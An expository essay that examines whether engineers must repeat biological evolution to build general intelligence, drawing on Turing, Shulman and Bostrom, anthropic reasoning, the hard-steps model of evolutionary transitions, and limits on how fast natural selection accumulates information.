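# Can Engineering Produce Intelligence Without Repeating Evolution?

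## What it would mean to build intelligence without repeating evolution

Biological evolution produced human intelligence over billions of years, without a designer. Nobody knows of another process that has produced intelligence of that kind unaided. Engineers have been trying to build machines with comparable abilities since the middle of the twentieth century, and people have asked for about as long whether they must repeat evolution to do it. The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec took evolution's success as a reason to expect that engineers will succeed too. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines this inference and partly defends it. The inference leaves open which path engineers would take, and it depends on two words, "intelligence" and "repeating", that people use in several senses.

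### What counts as intelligence

Intelligence here means competence across many kinds of task, measured against human performance. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides a test of this. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides it into ten equally weighted abilities drawn from the psychology of human testing, including reasoning, working memory, visual processing and the long-term storage of new information. Two OpenAI language models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025), scored 27% and 57% respectively, and both scored zero for storing new memories. The equal weights were chosen to favour breadth, so other weights would change the totals, and these scores do not show how later models would perform. The test also deliberately leaves out movement and touch, which animals evolved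 long before humans existed.

Hendrycks and colleagues use people as the standard because people are the only existing example of general intelligence. Several researchers think people are a poor standard. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) raises the objection that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, since people differ so much in ability, schooling, culture and access to tools. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, deny that human intelligence is general. On their account, evolution tuned humans to the skills needed to survive in the physical world, and we mistake those skills for the full range because we cannot perceive what lies outside them. They give chess as an example. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human player in history, but programs that are not especially hard to write play far better, so he is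 good only compared with other humans, who are bad at chess. Walking across a cluttered room, by contrast, is easy for people and hard for computers, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, which means success in every environment a computer could describe. They say a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain has enough of these, and that people, with finite memory and attention, handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems.

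Part of this disagreement is over the meaning of "general". But if the human mind is a collection of abilities suited to one way of life, then "reaching human intelligence" means reaching many different targets, and engineers may find shortcuts to some but not others. Shulman and Bostrom expected this unevenness. They take "human-level" to mean matching or exceeding people in virtually all domains of interest, and they thought a uniformly human-level machine was unlikely, except perhaps as a close copy of a brain, because software was already superhuman in many fields.

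A second disagreement matters more for the question of evolution. Some definitions of intelligence are based on what a system can do now, and others on how well it can learn. François Chollet, an AI researcher whose definition Goldfeder and colleagues discuss, measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account its initial knowledge and its experience. The source of an ability doesn't matter if the definition considers only what a system can do now, but under Chollet's definition a machine that starts with human knowledge gets less credit for using it. So two people could disagree about whether the same machine is intelligent.

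Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* in 2026 that current language models already show general intelligence. According to a summary by Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, they weigh evidence in tiers, from adequate conversation, through olympiad medals and doctoral-level problem solving, to revolutionary scientific discovery. They judge that the leading models meet the first two tiers, and they don't require the last because few humans would meet it either. This standard, like the others above, is behavioural. Goldfeder and colleagues set aside the separate question of whether a machine has experiences because, they say, no available test could settle it.

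### Selection, search and training

Natural selection is the spread of heritable variants that leave more descendants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* gives the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for it: individuals differ, the differences affect how many offspring they leave, and offspring tend to resemble their parents. Darwin illustrated the process with wolves. Wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey, starve less often and leave more long-legged young. Over many generations, selection can turn a light-sensitive patch into an eye without foresight or intention.

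An evolutionary algorithm is a computer program that imitates the evolutionary cycle. It starts with a population of candidate solutions, such as antenna shapes or settings for a robot's controller. It scores each one, copies the better ones with small random changes, discards the rest and repeats. A person has to write the scoring rule, called the fitness function. The programmer specifies what counts as a good solution but need not know what one looks like. Altenberg (2016), in *Evolutionary Computation*, contrasts solutions produced this way with those that engineers construct from first principles.

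Most AI today is trained by a different procedure, called gradient descent. A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, and a big network has many billions of them. Gradient descent calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the network's error on some examples, and by how much. It then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process many times. This can be done with a single network, without selecting survivors from a population.

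Pretraining, the first stage in making a large language model, uses gradient descent to train a network on a very large body of mostly human-made text. The network learns to predict the next piece of text from what came before. To do this well, it has to learn grammar, facts, and a good deal about how people argue and explain. Developers often follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which the system acts, receives a reward or a penalty for the result, and changes so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Reinforcement learning can also train a program from scratch, without any human text.

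All of these methods are tools of directed engineering when people with a goal use them. Directed engineering is a search for designs by agents who can use models, records and earlier designs to choose what to try next. This search can include an evolutionary algorithm, so engineering and evolution are not strict opposites.

### Process, cost and product

Repeating evolution means producing intelligence by running variation and selection again, in some medium. An engineer who wants to avoid this might hope to skip evolution's process, its scale or its products. Skipping the process means using a method other than variation and selection. Skipping the scale means using far less time, computation or trial and error than evolution did. Skipping the products means doing without the information that evolution has stored in genomes, brains and human behaviour.

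Engineers can repeat one part of evolution without repeating the others. A program that evolves on a fast computer still goes through evolution's process, since its ancestors varied, competed and left copies. But the process can take far less time, because a generation may last seconds where an animal's lasts years, and the programmer can reward exactly the skill they want. A language model skips that process because it is trained by gradient descent. Yet it relies heavily on what evolution produced, since nearly everything it learned from was written by people, whose evolved brains made their cultures possible.

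Whether the language model also avoided spending the time and resources that evolution needed depends on what we count. Training takes months, a tiny fraction of the history of life. But if we include a share of the evolution that produced the people who wrote the training text, most of the saving disappears. Both ways of counting are valid. The first is useful to somebody who already has the text and wants to know what it will take to build the next machine, and the second to somebody asking how hard it is to produce intelligence from nothing.

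A third kind of system also does without most of what evolution produced. A program that learns a game only by playing against itself takes little from human behaviour beyond the rules of the game and the design of the learner. But it learns only to play a game, which is far from competence across many tasks.

In the widest sense, all engineering depends on a product of evolution, because engineers themselves evolved. That is as true of bridges as of intelligent machines, so it does not help answer the question. The narrower question is how much evolved information goes into the machine and whether the machine would work without it.

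### Four routes

Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, listed three ways to make a human-equivalent machine in Robohub's *What would be the energy cost of artificially evolving human-equivalent AI?* (2014): design it, reverse-engineer it or evolve it. Training a general learner on data has since become the main approach and should be counted as a fourth.

Winfield says the attraction of running evolution again is that it "sidesteps the troublesome problem" of understanding how human intelligence works. The builder sets up the conditions and waits. But Winfield doubted that anybody could do this, because the energy needed to simulate and test so many creatures seemed prohibitive.

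Copying an evolved brain would make use of what evolution produced without repeating the process. In the purest form of this approach, brain emulation, a computer would reproduce a particular brain neuron by neuron. This would require very fine measurement but perhaps little theory of how thought works.

Designing from understood principles is closest to the popular picture of engineering, in which we work out what intelligence is and then build it. In principle, this route could avoid repeating evolution's process, using the resources it required, and copying most of what it produced, but it requires the most knowledge in advance. Someone who found the principles by studying brains would still be borrowing from evolution, though much less than someone who copied a brain.

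When people train a general learner on data, they design the learner and the training procedure, and the learner gets most of its knowledge from the data. How much this approach relies on what evolution produced depends on the data used. It relies most on evolution when the data are human writing and least when the learner generates its own experience.

Real projects mix the routes. A team may train a network whose layout someone worked out by reasoning about the problem, and choose its finer settings by trying many variants and keeping the best. Choosing settings this way looks a lot like selection, with a person doing the selecting, and Alan Turing had this arrangement in mind at the start of the field.

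### Turing's child machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test he called the imitation game. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing spent most of the paper answering objections, and in the last section he asked how someone might build a machine that could play the game.

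Turing thought programming was a bigger obstacle than hardware. He guessed that playing the imitation game well would need at most about a billion binary digits of storage, and he estimated that he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working steadily for fifty years would produce roughly a billion digits. He thought they might finish the job "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket", but he wanted a faster method.

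Turing suggested writing a program for a child's mind and then teaching it, instead of trying to program an adult mind. He observed that an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that there was so little mechanism that a programmer could supply it easily. He expected teaching the program to take about as much work as teaching a human child.

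Nobody would find a good child machine on the first attempt, so the experimenter would have to build one, see how well it learned, then try another and compare. Turing pointed out that this process resembles evolution. In his comparison, the structure of the child machine corresponds to the hereditary material, changes to the machine correspond to mutation, and the experimenter's judgment corresponds to natural selection.

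Turing expected the human version to be faster. Survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage, and an intelligent experimenter should be able to speed it up. The experimenter is also not limited to random mutations. "If he can trace a cause for some weakness", Turing wrote, he can probably think of a change that will cure it. Turing thus kept the outline of evolution's process but had a person choose the changes and judge the results.

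Turing kept evolution's product, intelligence, as the goal but proposed to reach it by teaching a machine through reward and punishment. Events that came shortly before a punishment would become less likely to recur, and those that led to a reward would become more likely. He built such a machine and taught it a few things, though he admitted his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. If a machine learns only this way, the information it receives can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, for example, would be punished for every wrong guess. Turing's remedy was to also give the machine orders and lessons in a language, which would greatly reduce the number of rewards and punishments needed by drawing on something humans had already made.

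None of this was evidence that the plan would work, and Turing told his readers that he had no very convincing arguments of a positive kind. Robin Gandy, a logician and friend of Turing's, later called the paper propaganda more than a deep contribution to philosophy, a remark that Jack Copeland quotes in his introduction to the text. The paper's argument depends mostly on two assumptions. One is that a newborn's brain contains little mechanism, which would mean that evolution stored only a little of what makes an adult intelligent.

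Turing's second reason for expecting the experimenter to work faster than evolution depends on his being able to trace a weakness to its cause. Yet a few pages later Turing says that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside it. Both statements can be true, because he thought this ignorance would be greatest late in the education of a machine whose basic design was already well tried. But the less the experimenter understands the design itself, the less he can choose which changes to make, and the more he has to try one and wait to see how the machine turns out.

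## What evolution's success implies about the difficulty of the problem

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, based the argument from evolution's success on two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution did that, we can do it too within centuries. Like Turing, he thought that people could in principle do so much faster than evolution by using their intelligence.

Moravec had made a similar case since the 1970s by comparing intelligence with flight. In a passage that Shulman and Bostrom quote, he says that birds, bats and insects "clearly demonstrated the possibility" of heavier-than-air flight before people mastered it. He thought natural intelligence should likewise give us great confidence that we can soon build our own. But an existence proof shows only that something can be done, and nobody could have worked out by studying birds how many years a flying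 machine would take.

Chalmers saw that someone could resist the argument by claiming that evolution had supernatural help, depended on a history too complex for us to duplicate, or needed an enormous amount of luck. In response, he reworded the premises to say that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". That change makes it more plausible that we could do the same, but it also makes the claim about evolution harder to establish, because the fossils and genomes that show we evolved don't directly show how lucky our ancestors were. Chalmers claimed only a prima facie case and added that every approach to AI had so far proved surprisingly difficult.

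### Two versions of the argument

Shulman and Bostrom split the argument according to the method that engineers would use. Their argument from problem difficulty leaves the method open, and runs roughly as follows:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, then it was not hard for evolution to produce.
3. If it was not hard for evolution, then building it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
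4. If building it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do it before too long.

Intelligence is hard to evolve, in the sense used here, if workable designs are rare, no smooth path of small improvements leads to them, and evolution succeeds only through extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with a case where human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets that have life. If intelligence is not hard to evolve, a smooth path leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and human-level intelligence appears on most planets that have life.

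The inference from evolution's success to engineers' success depends on how good engineers are at solving problems. We can't learn that from the history of life, so we would need separate evidence about the progress of AI research. Shulman and Bostrom point out that someone who is confident enough that AI researchers are clever doesn't need the argument, because they would expect success even on problems that evolution could hardly ever solve.

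In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, a set of slides for a talk, Shulman treats evolution as an upper bound on the difficulty of producing intelligence. He points out that fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission are all fairly easy for a modern civilization but hard for evolution. If we expect intelligent search to be much faster than evolution, the difficulty for us should be well below the bound. Shulman concedes that the speedup may vary by problem, and his examples come from physics and engineering, so they don't show how large it would be for intelligence.

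The other version, the argument from evolutionary algorithms, depends much less on engineers' ingenuity. It keeps the claims that evolution produced intelligence and that this was not hard, but replaces the claim about engineers with the claim that we will soon be able to run evolutionary algorithms with as much total power to improve designs as natural selection had in our ancestry. This version depends mainly on computing power, and Shulman and Bostrom judged that a straightforward simulation would stay out of reach even after another century of steadily faster chips. They expected shortcuts to help a great deal but couldn't estimate how much, so they relied instead on the argument from problem difficulty.

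Both versions depend on the claim that intelligence was not hard to evolve. If it was hard, an engineer who repeated evolution once would almost certainly fail. To succeed reliably, the engineer would have to simulate vast numbers of planets, which would multiply the computing required by many orders of magnitude.

### What our own existence can tell us

We can't infer from our existence that intelligence is fairly easy to evolve, because every evolved civilization finds that evolution produced its ancestors, whether this happens on most planets or on one in 10<sup>1000</sup>. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only certain situations contain anyone to observe them. Shulman illustrates the problem by comparing intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would not expect to find any animals that have it. Bats have it, so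 it probably isn't extremely hard. We can't reason the same way about intelligence, because nobody can live on a planet where it failed to evolve and notice its absence.

The same contrast weakens Moravec's analogy between flight and intelligence. People could have existed without birds or bats, so finding flying animals is evidence about how hard flight is to evolve. Finding that human intelligence evolved is not the same kind of evidence, because we had to be intelligent to make that observation.

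How far the selection effect undermines the argument depends on how we should reason from the fact that we exist and observe what we do, which is an unsettled question in philosophy. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two leading answers with an example they call God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people and puts them in separate rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people and puts them in separate rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this, you can't communicate with the other rooms, and you discover that you are in one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

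Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in some reference class, which here means everyone God created. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. You were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 10 in 1,000 chance, or 1%, if it landed tails. Finding yourself in one of those rooms is therefore 100 times as likely under heads as under tails, which raises the probability of heads to 100/101, about 99%.

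The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that, given that you exist, you should favour hypotheses on which many observers exist. Tails creates a hundred times as many people as heads, so before you see your room number you should think tails a hundred times as likely. Seeing the number then favours heads by a factor of a hundred, as before, which cancels the first factor and leaves the probability of heads at one half.

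If the rooms are planets and the reference class under SSA is evolved intelligent beings, then every member of that class comes from a planet where evolution succeeded, whether success is common or extremely rare. Since the observation was certain under either hypothesis, it should not change your confidence in either. Evolution's success on Earth therefore does not by itself support the claim that intelligence was not hard to evolve.

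SIA gives almost the opposite result. If intelligence evolves easily, the universe contains vastly more observers like us, so someone who began undecided should end up thinking the easy hypothesis 10<sup>1000</sup> times as likely as the hard one. Other evidence hardly matters against a factor that large. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, even if other evidence made the hard hypothesis a trillion trillion times as probable as the easy one, a believer in SIA should still be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not hard to evolve.

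SIA does not favour the easiest possible evolution, because we live on an old planet and see no sign of aliens. If intelligence arose quickly wherever there was life, more planets would have it, but fewer civilizations would have taken as long to evolve as ours did, and older ones might have colonized the Earth before we evolved. SIA is therefore compatible with intelligence usually taking billions of years to evolve, or arising some orders of magnitude less often than once per solar system.

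SIA has consequences that are hard to accept. If you give any probability above zero to the world containing infinitely many observers like you, SIA requires you to become certain that it does. It can also turn a slight suspicion that we live in a computer simulation into extreme confidence, because simulated observers could be so numerous. Shulman and Bostrom say that people who accept such consequences elsewhere may accept them here too, in which case the evolutionary argument is well supported. But these people would be drawing a strong conclusion about biology from a principle that uses almost no biological evidence.

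SSA has its own problem, because its answer depends on the choice of reference class. If the class in the coin toss contains only people who have learned that they are in the first ten rooms, the room number carries no information and the probability of heads stays at one half. Shulman prefers to treat Earth as a random sample from planets with civilizations, but does not claim this is the only reasonable choice. One advantage of this approach is that details of life's history still count as evidence unless the selection effect guaranteed them.

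### Intelligence outside the human line

The selection effect guarantees that we will find intelligence in our own ancestry, but not that we will find anything like it in octopuses. Convergent evolution, the independent appearance of a similar trait in separate lineages, can therefore show that some of the abilities behind human intelligence are not extremely hard to evolve.

Octopuses are the most distant example. According to Shulman and Bostrom, the last ancestor we share with them lived at least 560 million years ago, and earthworms descend from it too. It looked like a very small worm and had only a rudimentary nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles, along with memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and ravens, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, pass on patterns of tool use and deceive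 one another to protect hidden food. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food from a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and recognize themselves in mirrors, and one review judged them comparable to non-human great apes.

We can't tell from behaviour alone whether these animals' abilities are built on machinery they shared with our ancestors. Three papers published in *Science* in February 2025 examined bird brains. Birds lack the neatly layered neocortex of mammals, and Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) reports that this led anatomists a century ago to suppose that much of bird behaviour was reflex. Yet birds have sensory circuits equivalent to those of mammals in structure and function, and biologists disagreed about whether both groups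 had inherited them from a common ancestor.

*Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (2025) compares how these circuits develop in chicks, geckos and mammals. The pallium is the region of the forebrain that includes the mammalian cortex. The researchers recorded when neurons formed in the embryo, and which genes were active in individual cells and where. They found that birds and mammals build the circuits with different sets of genes. The University of the Basque Country's account of its researchers' work, *Birds have developed complex brains independently from mammals*, concludes that the circuits evolved separately.

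Birds and mammals did not evolve their complex forebrain circuits entirely separately. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2025) compared brain cells from chickens, mice and reptiles, and found that the bird pallium shares with the others most of its types of inhibitory neuron, the cells that dampen activity in other neurons. An article in Quanta Magazine also describes some inheritance from a common ancestor as likely. So evolution seems to have assembled these circuits at least twice, partly from old components. This is good evidence that the assembly was not absurdly difficult once the components existed, but it doesn't show how hard the components were to evolve.

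That limit applies to convergence generally. All these animals descend from creatures that already had neurons, and Shulman and Bostrom note that nervous systems evolved only once, so the selection effect could hide any amount of luck in their origin. Some less visible feature of the early nervous system could have mattered just as much. The eyes of humans, octopuses and flies, for example, look and work very differently, but all of them use proteins called opsins and some of the same control genes, which the common ancestor already had. Perhaps that ancestor also had, by great luck, an obscure genetic mechanism that made intelligence possible later.

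Human-level intelligence could also be hard to evolve from crow-level intelligence. No other living species has human-level abilities, so we have no second example. This absence is weaker evidence of difficulty than it looks, because humans took the niche of dominant tool-user and have caused mass extinctions, including the loss of every other hominid. If the first species to reach human-level intelligence usually prevents others from doing so, most civilizations will find no other such species on their planet, even where such intelligence evolves easily. Crow intelligence may also depend on a brain design that can't be developed much further, just as chess programs beat people at chess using methods that don't extend easily to other tasks.

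Convergent evolution rules out a long run of extreme luck between the first nervous systems and brains like those of crows and elephants, provided those brains are relevantly similar to ours. This is useful to an engineer who thinks the hard part of building intelligence is designing something like a brain. Evidence about luck before and after that period has to come from the timing of evolutionary steps.

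### What the timing of evolution shows

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that the time intelligence took to evolve on Earth and the time the Sun will support life differ only by a factor of about two, although the processes behind them seem unrelated. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. It would be an odd coincidence if the usual time happened to match the lifetime of the Sun. Carter thought it more likely that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable. In that case, intelligence never evolves on most planets, and on the few where it does, it tends to appear late.

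Carter attributed the long wait to a small number of "hard steps", evolutionary transitions that are each expected to take longer than a planet stays habitable. The economist Robin Hanson explained how these steps behave with an example about locks, which Shulman and Bostrom quote. Five locks must be picked by trial and error, with expected times of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Ordinarily you could tell the locks apart by how long each took. But suppose that people have only one hour to pick all five in order, and that you hear only about those who succeed. In one such success, the times were about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two easy locks still stand out, but the three hard ones look alike. Even a lock with an expected time of a million years would take about 0.2 or 0.3 hours in the successful cases, because anyone who spent much longer on it would have run out of time.

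The time left over at the end behaves much like the gaps between hard locks. With many hard locks, a successful person will usually finish just before the hour is up. We can therefore use the time left to put a rough limit on the number of hard locks, but not on how hard they were.

The mathematics is short. Suppose that each hard step has a small constant chance of happening per year, and that the steps must happen in order. The chance of completing all *n* within a time *t* is then roughly proportional to *t*<sup>*n*</sup>. Among planets where all the steps happen within the habitable period *T*, the fraction where they have already happened by time *t* is

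(*t*/*T*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

The chances of the individual steps cancel out, so their difficulty doesn't affect the timing. Earth has used about 4.5 billion years and may have about 1.1 billion left, so *t*/*T* is 4.5/5.6, or 0.80. With seven hard steps, the fraction of successful planets that finish as early as Earth did is 0.80<sup>7</sup>, about 21%, in line with the figure Hanson calculated. The fraction would be 80% with one hard step, about 1% with twenty, and less than one in a billion with a hundred.

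Seven is therefore a soft limit, since an outcome with a probability of 21% is not rare. But the calculation is strong evidence against luck having sped up evolution at hundreds of points. It also limits how many hard steps could have come recently. If there were seven and the last came with the appearance of humans, the other six should be scattered at random over the preceding 4.5 billion years. The chance that any of them falls in the 6 million years since our line split from that of chimpanzees is under 1%.

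There could still be one hard step in that short period, and the model puts no limit on how hard it could be. Shulman concludes that a machine with the intelligence of a mouse or a chimpanzee might give little warning of when a human-level one would follow. The timing is also evidence against intelligence evolving very easily. If it usually arose in the first 1% of a planet's habitable period, we would be very unlikely to find ourselves four-fifths of the way through Earth's.

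Timing also can't reveal whether evolution was lucky in which nervous system it produced first. Several designs may have been possible, of which only a few could ever scale up to human intelligence. If the first to appear filled the available niches and shut out the rest, most planets would get stuck with a poor design. On the lucky planets, the timing would look normal, because a good design takes no longer to evolve than a poor one. Shulman and Bostrom admit that neither Carter's model nor Hanson's can detect such dead ends. They add that engineers who reach a dead end can go back and try something else more easily than evolution can.

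They judge that convergence and timing together give mixed evidence under SSA, perhaps moderately supporting the view that intelligence was not hard to evolve.

### A history without hard steps

Most of the debate over hard steps took place among astrophysicists, economists and futurists. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, used Earth's history to question whether there were any hard steps. They considered the five candidates that other researchers propose most often: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, cells with a nucleus, multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, which is the main reason for thinking it improbable.

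But a transition can look unique for other reasons. One is that the other lineages that made it died out. Biologists widely treated the origin of chloroplasts, the parts of plant and algal cells that carry out photosynthesis, as a single event more than a billion years ago. Then they found that the ancestors of an amoeba, *Paulinella chromatophora*, had acquired similar structures from different bacteria only 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three such amoeba species are known. If a group that small had died out in the distant past, we would probably never know it had existed.

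A successful innovation can also prevent its own repetition. The first organisms to release oxygen may have outcompeted any others that were starting to evolve the same ability. Early life may have changed the atmosphere so much that life could not begin again. Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence could have evolved several times among our relatives, and that our species then prevented it from evolving again by dominating the niche. They add that tool use, problem solving and learned traditions all occur in other lineages, so the supposed final step may have been smaller than it appears.

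Geologists can think of many things that could have delayed the evolution of intelligence, although Carter had found it hard to think of any. The best-studied candidate is oxygen. The highest permanent settlements suggest that humans need at least 53 to 59% of the present level, which the atmosphere has held reliably for only about 400 million years, the last 9% of the Earth's history. On this account, humans appeared late because the necessary conditions arose late, and each evolutionary transition could have followed fairly soon after conditions allowed it. Mills and colleagues present this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, which they say they have not falsified. Their dates fit the hard-steps model reasonably well, with the candidate steps coming about 0.84 billion years apart on average.

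Hanson (2025), in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, accepts that any single transition might have waited for oxygen or some other condition, but he finds the overall pattern unexplained. The gaps between the transitions are similar to one another and to the time that life on Earth has left. A handful of hard steps would produce this pattern, which is otherwise a remarkable coincidence. He also points to the apparently empty universe, estimating that civilizations visible from far away arise about once per million galaxies, so something on the path to them must be extremely unlikely. If no step requires a long search, perhaps life has to reach the right state at some point and gets only one try. He thinks Mills and colleagues should at least discuss where that could have happened.

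I think the even spacing of the transitions is only suggestive, because there are just five of them and they were chosen partly because they look important. But the lack of any sign of alien civilizations is a serious difficulty.

Mills and colleagues point out that most people who search for alien signals are not puzzled by the silence, because they have covered so little of the search space. That is a fair reply about faint signals, but a weaker one to the argument that an expanding civilization would have had plenty of time to reach us.

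Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, combines the two accounts. He keeps the hard steps but adds periods after them in which the next step can't happen because the planet is still changing. Oxygen, for example, built up in the atmosphere only about half a billion years after photosynthesis began to release it. If these delays add up to Δ, the last of *n* steps should come on average at

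(*nT* + Δ)/(*n* + 1).

Watson estimates that humans arrived 80% of the way through Earth's habitable period of 5.7 billion years. That timing best fits four hard steps if there were no delays, or between two and three if delays totalled 1.5 billion years. He suggests oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells and the emergence of humans as hard steps, but grants that a history with no hard steps is also defensible.

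Future observations of planets around other stars could help to decide whether evolution on Earth involved hard steps. If oxygen-producing photosynthesis was a hard step, astronomers should almost never find a planet where it has filled the atmosphere with oxygen. If there are no hard steps, such atmospheres should be common on planets that have had life for long enough. Watson warns that oxygen can also form without life, so astronomers would need to find a gas such as methane alongside it.

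Most of the disputed steps don't matter to an engineer, though. Building a thinking machine doesn't require inventing photosynthesis or a complex cell or, in Shulman's example, designing multicellularity, since we already have computers. The step from clever animals to people matters most, and the two sides disagree sharply about it. Mills and colleagues see it as a difference of degree and think other hominins may also have made it. Watson considers it unlikely, because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years. Detecting oxygen in a distant planet's atmosphere would not settle this disagreement.

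## How natural selection and engineering search for designs

Whatever part luck played, evolution reached intelligence through natural selection, which is one way of searching for designs. An engineer hoping to get there faster needs to know how much information natural selection gains from each generation and how much another method could gain.

### One cycle of selection

In Darwin's wolves, the cycle starts when a cell makes a mistake copying its DNA. The copying machinery gets about one letter in 100,000 wrong. Proofreading and repair correct most of these errors, leaving at most about one in ten billion letters wrong in cells with a nucleus, according to molecular biology figures that Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* cites. The mistakes arise regardless of what wolves need, so a starving pack is no more likely than a well-fed one to produce a cub with longer legs. Sex adds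 variety by shuffling the genes of two parents.

Over the next few years, the cub may learn where deer cross the river, fight off infections and find a mate. Selection retains only the number of the cub's young that grow up to breed, which doesn't show why it had that many. A wolf with an unusually good nose may drown in its first winter, so that the good nose is lost with it, and short sight may spread a little because a short-sighted wolf wandered into a valley full of deer. Such accidents average out only over many wolves and many generations.

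Each generation inherits its parents' genes but not what they learned, except for what it picks up by watching them. Every animal in a lineage also has to function well enough to survive and breed, so the lineage can't go without a working heart for a thousand generations while a better one evolves.

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, sets out the standard mathematics of this cycle before changing it to fit machines. If fitness *f* is the number of offspring, and nothing mutates, the average fitness rises in each generation by

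Var(*f*) / mean(*f*).

Suppose half the wolves leave 1.1 offspring each and the other half 0.9. The mean is 1 and the variance is 0.01, so the mean rises by 0.01 in the next generation, to 1.01. This is a version of Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem, and it means that selection can only work with differences that already exist in the population. When they run out, progress stops until mutation supplies more.

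But most mutations do harm, so mutation also lowers the average. If the best design is a narrow peak, where almost any change is disastrous, its descendants soon lose it. The population can then settle on a worse design whose neighbours are nearly as good. Biologists call this the survival of the flattest, and experiments with viruses have confirmed it. Selection therefore tends to find designs that tolerate copying errors, which may not be the best ones available.

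### How fast selection can write a genome

The physicist David MacKay tried to work out how much information selection can put into a genome per generation, in a calculation he published in 1999 and repeated in a 2003 textbook. His model has a genome of *G* sites, each in a good or a bad state, and an individual's fitness is the number of good sites. In each generation the population doubles, and then the less fit half dies.

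If genomes of *G* sites start out random, the average individual has *G*/2 good sites, and individuals differ from this by about √*G*/2. Removing the lower half of a bell curve raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, which here is 0.4√*G*. If the survivors reproduce sexually, shuffling their genes restores much of the lost variation, and the population can gain a similar amount in the next generation. With a hundred million sites, the gain is about 4,000 good sites per generation at the start.

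Without sex, the gain is at most about one bit per generation. Two useful mutations that arise in different individuals can never come together in a descendant, so the lineages that carry them compete until one is gone. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) draws the same contrast and also gives a limit on how many sites a population can maintain against mutation. If each site mutates with probability μ, an asexual population can maintain about 1/μ sites, while a sexual one with free shuffling can maintain up to 1/μ². If μ is 1 in 10,000, these limits are about 10,000 and 100 million sites.

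Robert Worden, who works on theoretical neuroscience at University College London, had calculated in 1995 that sex makes no such difference. His limit for a species with *N* offspring per pair is about log<sub>2</sub>(*N*/2) bits per generation, so if each pair has four young and two survive, the species gains at most one bit per generation. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) calls it absurd to assume, as MacKay does, that fitness adds up site by site. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell needs all its enzymes. If one fails, the others are useless, so fitness is closer to a product than a sum. Similarly, a protein does not fold a little better with each correct letter in its gene.

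The objection works well against the evolution of new machinery but less well against the tuning of existing machinery, since many traits depend on many genes that each have a small effect. Worden also concedes that his proof wasn't rigorous. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) proved a general limit in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, and it is much higher than Worden's when selection on each gene is weak.

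Hledík and colleagues measure information by how far selection shifts the probable outcomes of evolution away from what chance alone would produce. Fixing one DNA letter out of four possibilities, for example, counts as two bits. They compare this information with the fitness differences needed to produce it, which are limited because an animal can only have so many young. When selection on a gene is strong, a population gains about one bit per unit of fitness difference, because much of the selection speeds up the gene's spread and little of it changes the final outcome. When selection is weak, the number of bits gained per unit can be as high as the number of individuals in the population. They attribute the stricter limits found earlier by Worden and others to models that left out chance.

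Their bound would allow a population like that of early humans to fill 10% of the genome with information in about a million generations, at 600 bits per generation. They doubt this happened, because some selection was surely strong and some reversed direction.

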